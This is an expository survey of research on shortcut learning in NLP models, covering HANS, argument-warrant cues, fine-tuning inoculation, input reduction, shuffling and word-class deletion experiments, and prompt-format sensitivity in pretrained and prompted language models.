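MultiNLI's training data gives good reason to suspect that models learn these shortcuts. It contains 2,158 items that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. The contradicting items may do little to discourage the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", so a model could keep the rule and add an exception for negation.

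HANS has 30,000 items, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Each rule has ten templates, half producing items on which the rule is right and half producing items on which it is wrong. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either order, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur in each relevant construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

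They tested four models. DA (decomposable attention) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in order, SPINN also receives the grammatical structure, and BERT is the only one with earlier training on general text. Each pair of HANS scores below gives accuracy where the rule is right, then where it is wrong:

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
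| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

On items where the rule gives the wrong answer, the four models got between 1% and 16% right, which random errors can't produce. HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so a model that guessed evenly among the three labels would get about two thirds of these items right.

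People did not find these items harder. Crowdworkers scored 76% overall, with 75% where the right answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not. Three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworker scores exclude the more than half of participants who failed a simple control question. HANS was harder for crowdworkers than MultiNLI, on which crowdworkers scored 92% in an earlier study, but it was about equally hard whether or not the right answer was "entailment". The estimate from the first section is therefore more trustworthy here than it was for SNLI's easy and hard items. If BERT followed a rule on some share of the items and did the task on the rest, that share was 79% for lexical overlap, 95% for subsequences and 82% for constituents.

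The scores do not show which of the three rules a model used. A constituent is also a subsequence, and a subsequence consists of words from the premise, so a model that follows only the lexical-overlap rule fails on all three kinds of item. DA must be using the lexical-overlap rule, because it has no information about word order.

BERT did not follow any of the rules strictly, judging by its results on individual templates. It accepted every passive item, whether the hypothesis kept the roles ("The tourists supported the authors") or reversed them. With subordinate clauses, its answers depended on the first word. It always accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran", but accepted such clauses only about half the time after words like "unless" and "if". On sentences with "and", BERT was correct on 39% of the items where the rule gives the wrong answer. It also wrongly rejected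 23% of the valid hypotheses from such sentences, so part of that 39% came from a general tendency to reject.

Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from the premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, unfamiliar sentence without a negation would get much the same results. The MultiNLI scores show that the models do not always answer "entailment", but not why they did so on HANS. Attributing the errors to word overlap requires evidence that overlap itself affects the models' answers.

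### Cue words in arguments

A researcher can also remove a suspected cue from the test. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) does this with a task about unstated assumptions, called warrants. One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The model must pick the warrant that connects them, either "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" or "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct, because the second would make the reason support the opposite claim.

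*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that simple neural models did no better than guessing when trained on data doubled in size by adding reversed items. It interprets this as evidence that looking only at which words occur is not enough to solve the task. BERT later scored 77.0% in the best of twenty runs, close to the 79.8% scored by untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world and BERT had only 1,210 training items.

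A word's coverage is the share of items in which it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants, and its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Always choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing when both or neither contained it, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. The same strategy would score about 52% on the test items alone, where coverage was 77% but productivity only 52%. BERT must therefore have used much more than this one word.

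When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without claims or reasons, its best run reached 71.2% accuracy. Adding the reasons raised the best run by about four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. They add these figures together and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. The sum is doubtful because it uses only the best runs. The median run scored 67.5% with warrants alone, but 57.4% with reasons added and 50.3% with claims added. BERT's median with the complete argument is stronger evidence of reliance on cues, because at 71.2% it was less than four points above the median with warrants alone.

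To balance the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the claim negated. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the other warrant becomes the right one. Each warrant is right in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, scored a median of 50.5% on the balanced test and 53.3% in its best run.

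Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Its score on the balanced dataset does not establish this alone, because a model that followed the arguments but overlooked the negation in the claim would also get one item of each pair right. But such a model would be expected to do much worse without the claims and reasons, and BERT did nearly as well without them. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that BERT's original score came from cues in the warrants.

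### Training on a few of the hard items

If a model has an ability but fails to apply it to unfamiliar items, a little practice on such items might be enough to correct this. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried this on six challenge sets, using the brief fine-tuning outlined in the first section. They used ESIM and DA for inference and two other models for reading comprehension:

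| Challenge set | What it changes | Effect of the extra training | Likely source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | gap nearly closes, original score holds | gap in the training data |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | gap nearly closes, original score holds | gap in the training data |
| Spelling errors | misspells a word | little change on either test | weakness of the model |
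| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | little change on either test | weakness of the model |
| Numerical reasoning | uses new items about quantities | gap closes, original score falls | shift in the task |
| Jia and Liang's distractions | adds a misleading sentence | about 60% of the gap closes, original score falls | shift in the task |

Training ESIM on 100 more items, less than 0.03% of the number in MultiNLI's training data, closed over 90% of the gap on the word-overlap and negation sets. The length-mismatch result is weaker than it looks in the table, because ESIM had initially lost only 2.5 points on that set. A version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did not adapt any better to spelling errors.

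Both models closed the gap on numerical reasoning, ESIM with 100 items and DA with 750, but they probably did not learn arithmetic from so few. About 35% of the items have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind get over 80% of the set right. Researchers can also learn little from the method when nearly all items in a challenge set have the same label, since the model can then close the gap by always giving that label.

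If extra training closes the gap, that gives only limited support to the brittleness explanation. By training on a hundred items that end in "and true is true", a model can learn to ignore the phrase and answer as it did before. This restores its original score, including any part that came from shortcuts. The phrase is also a poor test of reliance on shared words because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, adding it to a hypothesis reduces the overlap with the premise.

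### A hundred training runs

Results for one trained model may not hold for another of the same design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. They varied only the order of the training items and the random starting values of the small final layer that chooses the label. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS they differed widely in some groups of items where the rule gives the wrong answer:

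| Items on which the rule is wrong | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all templates | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The swapped items are pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The single BERT model in the original HANS study got none of them right. Later runs showed that this score depended heavily on chance, so it does not establish that BERT is completely unable to use word order. The failure on passives did not depend on chance in this way.

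Every run scored at least 93% on the lexical-overlap items where the rule gives the right answer. The best run therefore accepted at least 93% of the valid hypotheses and rejected 55% of the invalid ones, so it did not strictly follow the rule. By the same estimate as before, the share of lexical-overlap items on which a model followed the rule ranged from about 40% in the best run to about 90% in the worst, a difference that the MultiNLI scores did not reveal.

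The runs may also fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who examined how the 100 models' parameters were related. The models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lay in separate "basins", regions of parameter values that fit the training data well. This suggests that training on the same data can lead to two different solutions, one closer to the overlap rule than the other.

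### The few items that contradict the rule

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, searched the training data for the source of the better results. They found 727 items in MultiNLI (about 0.2% of the training data) whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

To test whether such items matter, they sorted all non-entailed training items by how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, removed those with the most overlap, and retrained the models. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS overall, the score a model gets by always answering "entailment". Removing the same number of random items did not cause this drop. The experiment supplies much of the evidence missing from HANS itself,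 because changing the link between overlap and label in training changed the models' behaviour on HANS.

The gains also appeared where the training data had the most counterexamples. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples involved lexical overlap. The smaller version of RoBERTa, which was trained on about ten times as much general text as BERT, scored 88.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, counting both items where the rule is right and items where it is wrong. It scored 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part.

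Models seem to learn the common pattern first and the exceptions later. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. BERT also improved on exceptions in MultiNLI that it had not seen in training, so it was not simply memorising them. Stopping training when MultiNLI accuracy levels off, as is usual, therefore produces a model that relies more on the common pattern than it needs to.

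Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise well from a few counterexamples but do not extend what they learn to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. The models in the removal experiment may still have had the underlying knowledge. Without the counterexamples, the overlap rule fits the training data even better, so training does less to make a model use any ability it has to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues had made a similar point about BERT. Other tests indicated that it could distinguish subjects from objects, but MultiNLI contained little evidence of how that distinction affects inference. On this account, BERT had part of the necessary ability and still followed a shortcut, so both explanations of its drop can be true.

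The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also found that models tend to treat sentences with the same words as paraphrases, even when their meanings differ, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data contained 247 counterexamples, but the same version of RoBERTa classified only 42.6% of a challenge set of such pairs correctly. When the researchers trained models directly on challenge items, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS, but only about 90% on the paraphrase pairs after nearly 12,000 items. HANS is fairly easy to learn because its short sentences come from thirty templates.

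### When the repair is another shortcut

A model that improves after training on challenge items may have learned only how those items look. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, barely more than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake answers.

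McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 new items from the HANS templates, and it then scored almost perfectly on HANS. To see what it had learned, they repeated the training several times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested BERT on those:

| Template left out of the extra training | Right answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
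| Unless the senators ran, … → The senators ran. | not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, … → The banker ran. | entailed | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | entailed | 100% | 0% |

The "because" row shows that, after the extra training, BERT rejected nearly every clause of this kind, whatever word introduced it, so the first two rows alone make the repair look more successful than it was. BERT's average over the "unless" and "because" items fell from 75% to about 52%, so it distinguished them less well than before. BERT also seems to have learned to reject all the passive items, because the extra training included passives only with hypotheses that do not follow.

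The repair partly carried over to a construction that does not occur in HANS. The researchers also tested BERT on items that compare two things, such as a cat that is "not more nasty" than a dog. On short items of this kind, its accuracy where the overlap rule is wrong rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy where the rule is right stayed at 100%. If BERT had just learned to reject everything, its accuracy where the rule is right would have fallen. On long items, accuracy where the rule is wrong rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

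In controlled experiments, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that when counterexamples made up about 1% of the training data or less, models tended to switch to a new superficial feature instead of the intended one. Inoculation with a hundred items is far below that level. The 727 items in MultiNLI are too, although they are real sentences of many kinds and may be harder to handle with a single new rule. Niven and Kao report a similar effect in their argument task, where training on items with negated claims lifted models above chance. They attribute the gain to new cues that link claims with warrants.

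Fixing a model's errors by training it on a few examples therefore supports the brittleness explanation only if the model also improves on items that differ from those examples and does not start failing where the old rule was right. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) proposes checking the first condition with training and test items that differ in controlled ways. Even a fairly strong model can fail the second condition. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a large RoBERTa model that draws inferences from tables did better on edited items after training on 100 to 300 of them, but worse on the original tests.

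### HANS-type items and newer models

BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI still fails on most items where the lexical-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on these items. A method that finds likely shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised the second score to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of almost 19 points over three runs. These results show that the training data still encourage the rule, but they are weak evidence about today's prompted models.

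*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested prompted models on items built around the same three rules. They too favoured "entailment" and had trouble when that answer was wrong. Most did well on lexical overlap and worst on constituents, where Gemini-Pro scored 47.2%, compared with 76.2% on ordinary items. Fine-tuned BERT did worst on subsequences, so the prompted models had a different pattern of errors. These models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores can't be used to estimate how current systems would perform.

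*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more recent Qwen2.5-72B did best on datasets in which premise and hypothesis shared more words. This is only a correlation between datasets, and those with more overlap may also have easier inferences. To show that such a model follows the overlap rule, a researcher would again have to compare its accuracy on items where the rule gives the right answer with its accuracy on items where it gives the wrong one. These items should be new, because HANS has been public since 2019 and a current model may have been trained on its sentences or templates.

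## Why do models still answer correctly after the meaning has been removed?

The tests so far changed an item but left it answerable, and measured whether the score dropped. Researchers also damage the input until a person could hardly work out the answer, for instance by deleting every noun, and check whether the model still gets it right. If it does, it may be using a shortcut, a memorised answer or knowledge it already had, or the damage may have left more of the meaning in place than the researchers thought.

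### Deleting the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a method called input reduction. They estimated how much a model's confidence in its answer would fall without each word, deleted the word that mattered least, and repeated this while the answer stayed the same. This reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

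Reduced SQuAD questions had 2.3 words on average, and reduced SNLI hypotheses had 1.5. Crowdworkers' F1 score fell from 80.6 on the original SQuAD questions to 31.7 on the reduced ones. On SNLI, their accuracy on entailments fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, but on contradictions it fell only to 60.6%.

The procedure searches for an input on which the model keeps its answer, and that input can be far from anything the model saw in training. The result therefore does not show that the model answered the full question by looking at "did". Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. After they trained the models to be unsure about reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed, but reduced SQuAD questions became longer, averaging 5.0 words. So a model's response to nonsense can change a good deal with little effect on its normal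 performance.

The first deletion in a reduction is sometimes more informative than the last, because a question missing one word is still close to an ordinary question. One paragraph says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised. The procedure first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The shortened question does not identify the team, but the model's confidence barely changed. This suggests that the model relied little on the team's name.

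### Shuffling the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding. They selected items the models had answered correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five tasks with two possible answers, 75.7% to 89.4% of answers stayed correct. Guessing gives 50%, so even at the lower figure the models kept about half of their advantage over guessing. On a sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7% because the models rejected most of the shuffled sentences, so they could detect scrambled word order when the task required it.

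Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each MultiNLI pair in 100 different ways. RoBERTa gave the original label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs. With 100 versions, a high figure is easy to reach, since a model with only a 5% chance of giving the original label to each version, independently of the others, would reach 99%. The average is more useful. Where RoBERTa had labelled the intact pair correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, whereas a model that ignored word order completely would have done so for all of them.

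Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and chose the original label for 58% and 38% of them. But Sinha and colleagues had selected only shuffled pairs for which RoBERTa predicted the original label, so RoBERTa scored 100% by construction and the comparison exaggerates its lead. They also cite a fairer comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which untrained crowdworkers chose the original label for only about 35% of damaged NLI items. It's also unclear whether the original label is still right, because if a scrambled sentence has no meaning, it entails nothing, and "neutral" is a defensible answer for every pair.

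Shuffling may also remove less meaning than it seems to. In any order, the words "bone", "chewed" and "dog" suggest that the dog did the chewing. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that, in experiments with people and a language model, word order and word endings in English and Russian mostly repeated what the words' meanings already indicated. A model that neglects word order can therefore understand many ordinary sentences and still fail on HANS, which deliberately uses nouns that could plausibly swap roles.

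Recent models can also recover a lot from scrambled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answers to competition problems from written-out reasoning. They still got 62% to 90% right when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but less than 3% when the words were replaced with random ones.

### Removing a whole class of words

Deleting words removes information that shuffling leaves in place. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole word classes, such as every noun, from a dataset, using a program that labels parts of speech. The accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on intact MultiNLI items fell from 83.7% to 69.8% on items without nouns. On the first round of ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model, RoBERTa's accuracy fell further, from 73.8% to 43.7%. They concluded that MultiNLI contains more artefacts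 than ANLI.

Some of the damaged items still carry some meaning. One premise that had lost its nouns was "To be sure, not all are", with the hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT correctly answered "contradiction". A careful reader might too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the sentences are about. BERT also correctly labelled the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered" as neutral. The clue there may have been "powdered", because crowdworkers often added such details to make a hypothesis uncertain.

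Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the test to other GLUE tasks. RoBERTa classified 94.6% of film-review sentences correctly with their nouns and 87.3% without. A review that still contains "unclassifiably awful" is plainly negative even without its nouns. They also tested whether RoBERTa could guess the missing nouns. It restored 34.1% when only one was missing from a sentence, but 14.7% when all of them were. Guessing the missing words can therefore explain only part of the accuracy that remains.

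### The same damage with large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether prompted large language models also answer correctly after such damage to the input, and whether memorisation could explain those correct answers. They compared eight prompted models with fine-tuned models on GLUE and ANLI. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 through a hosting service.

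The models differ in how well they do on intact items, so the researchers calculated retention, the share of its above-chance performance that a model keeps:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, which gives an *R* of 72%. An *R* of 100% means no loss, and 0% means accuracy fell to chance.

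Damaged input also pushed many models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items, compared with 52% when the items were intact. Such a shift lowers accuracy even if the model can still partly distinguish the items. To correct for it, the researchers took the score a model gave each possible answer and subtracted that answer's average score over all items with the same damage. Suppose "neutral" averages 3.0 and "contradiction" 1.0, and one item gets 3.1 and 1.8. The model's raw answer is "neutral", but the corrected scores are 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer becomes "contradiction". The correction, which doesn't use the right answers, raised DeepSeek's retention on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

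The table gives accuracy on intact items and retention without nouns, both in per cent. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds:

| System | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, kept | ANLI, intact | ANLI, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
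| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% is probably too low, because the service returned no answer scores for that model, so the researchers could not correct for any preference it had for one answer. Model size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

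Unlike the other models, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This may mean that reasoning changes how a model uses damaged text, but the result comes from one model, tested on 400 items per task and without the correction. All the models received only one wording of the instructions for each task, so the exact percentages could differ under another prompt.

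The contrast between the two datasets doesn't by itself prove that shortcuts are responsible. ANLI's premises are longer, and in the first two rounds they come from Wikipedia, so its items may depend more on names and other nouns. The gap was much smaller when verbs were removed instead of nouns, with the open models keeping 66% to 79% on MultiNLI and 49% to 60% on ANLI. When adverbs were removed, the gap reversed, and the models kept 73% to 77% on MultiNLI and 82% to 84% on ANLI. The tagging scheme counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the larger drop on MultiNLI fits that dataset's known negation cues, although deleting "not" also changes what a sentence means.

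### Memorised items or remaining cues?

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. If the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen restored it in 29% of MultiNLI items and in 27% to 34% of items from the three ANLI rounds.
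- They measured how probable the least likely words of each item were to a model, because these should be less surprising in a text it has seen. OLMo 3 32B had its highest scores on the first two rounds of ANLI.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model, for exact stretches of the items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either dataset.

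None of this suggests that the models had greater exposure to MultiNLI, the dataset on which performance dropped less. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found with the other items in the same dataset. Across the four open models, only seven of 80 such comparisons showed a reliable difference, not all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

This is a weak test of memorisation. A model that has read a premise on Wikipedia may be better at filling in missing nouns, but the premise alone doesn't give it the label, which also depends on the hypothesis. The researchers found too few of the hypotheses in the training data to make a comparison. Their search would also miss reformatted copies of the benchmark, and it gives no information about the hosted models' training data.

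To test the shortcut explanation, they split the items into easy ones, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. The explanation predicts a smaller loss on easy items as long as the damage leaves their cues intact. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy MultiNLI items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, 10.2 fewer when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 fewer when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern.

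The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as "no" and many of the strongest cues with them. Easy items then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in these three models. General ease can't explain this, because items that are easy for reasons other than these cues should stay easier whichever words are missing.

The other five models did not follow this pattern consistently. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the premise was removed, and Mistral and Grok showed none. The hosted models may have used cues that the simple classifier misses, such as word overlap, or memorised parts of MultiNLI. The evidence for hypothesis cues on the old benchmark therefore comes mainly from three open models.

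### Items that no model had seen

New items can rule out memorisation for all eight models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for them in two styles. For the first, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and saw examples from its training data. For the second, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only items on which the labels agreed and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, bringing the total to 368 new items.

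The two styles use premises from the same pool, which removes one weakness of comparing MultiNLI with ANLI. A classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the items in MultiNLI's style right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The table gives accuracy on intact cue-free items, followed by retention for each style under two kinds of damage:

| Model | Cue-free, intact | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
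|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

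Without nouns, all eight models kept more accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style than on cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. On cue-free items, all seven lost more accuracy from removing nouns than from removing everything except nouns and verbs, as one would expect if nouns carry much of the meaning. On items in MultiNLI's style, all seven lost less from removing nouns.

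Memorisation cannot produce this pattern on sentences written after the models were trained. Among the MultiNLI-style items, the easy ones also lost 11 to 28 points less than the hard ones when the nouns were removed, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. So the hosted models and Grok can use these cues too, although they had shown little sign of it on MultiNLI itself.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. With about 150 items per style, a difference of a few points, such as DeepSeek's when nouns are removed, could be chance. All eight models saw the same items, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most items had a label from just one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could affect how much of their meaning remains when some words are removed.

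"Cue-free" is also slightly too strong a name, because it covers only known cues. Proebsting and Poliak found that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on one language model's text did better on text from other language models than on human text. Text from different language models thus seems to share patterns that a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses would miss. These patterns might explain part of the 37% to 57% that the models kept on cue-free items without nouns. Some of those items may also have remained partly answerable, as the "not all" and "every single" examples did. The volunteers labelled only intact items, so there is no human score for comparison.

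### Answering from background knowledge

A model can also answer correctly without the evidence because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. They damaged the passages and left the questions intact. Because most models answered "yes" more often as the evidence got worse, they measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is "yes" gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

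On BioASQ, the five models in this comparison kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC without any evidence, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. Cues like those in MultiNLI hypotheses can't explain the BioASQ result, because a simple classifier that saw only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. The models also kept 83% to 96% of their above-chance AUC when only nouns and verbs remained in the BioASQ passages, compared with 38% to 47% on MultiNLI, so function words mattered much less on BioASQ.

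The researchers think the models most likely answer from biomedical knowledge. A model that has learned from medical texts that a drug causes a certain side effect can confirm it without the passage. It doesn't need to have seen the question before, and the researchers found no sign that it had. Without evidence, the models did about as well on a related set of factual BioASQ questions newer than their training data as on older ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model used the evidence, even though biomedical knowledge isn't a shallow cue.

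A model that answers from memory when the evidence is missing may still use the evidence when it is there. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied three models that labelled texts about public figures. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the person, their labels followed the text. They relied on memory only when the text lacked the relevant information.

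### Using a cue and being able to do without it

The same could be true of cues. All eight models answered 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items correctly, 1 to 5 points below their scores on items in MultiNLI's style. The models could therefore draw these inferences without the known cues, yet they still used such cues when the nouns were removed. The scores may be inflated, because the researchers kept only items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and these are likely to be easier than average.

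Retention measures what a model can do with the remaining words, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model follows a cue when the whole item is available. Suppose one model always follows the cue, and another compares premise and hypothesis whenever it can and uses the cue only when words are missing. Both would keep much of their score on damaged MultiNLI-style items. The first would do poorly on intact items without the cue, but none of the eight models did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore argue that retention is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model.

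The cue-free items remove the known cues, but the experiment has no items designed to make a cue point to the wrong answer. A model that draws the right inference without a cue might still follow a misleading one.

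## Why do answers change with spelling, wording and layout?

Edits to spelling, wording and layout normally leave the right answer unchanged, so they test for over-sensitivity.

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the invariance test standard. The researcher makes an edit that shouldn't change the correct label and counts how often the model's prediction changes. Since two different predictions can't both be right, the test also works on unlabelled text, such as tweets to airlines. Swapping two neighbouring letters ("thanks" to "thakns") changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of the predictions of five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, one swap changed 18.2% of BERT's predictions and 12.0% of RoBERTa's.

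In the same task, the two models changed about a tenth of their answers when a person's name was replaced in both questions. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign of a name-based shortcut, which is plausible because a name can be associated with a label in the training data. A swapped letter rarely has such an association, so failures on typos need another explanation.

### Changing only the layout

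Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of each question and changed only the prompt's layout, such as colons, spaces, capital letters in headings, and whether options were labelled with letters or numerals. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task.

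One task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. With the headings "passage:" and "answer:", accuracy was 4.3%. Without the two colons it was 82.6%, so the model could evidently do much of the task. The researchers always took the valid answer the model gave the highest probability, so badly formatted replies can't explain the low score. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong types, perhaps towards a single rare one.

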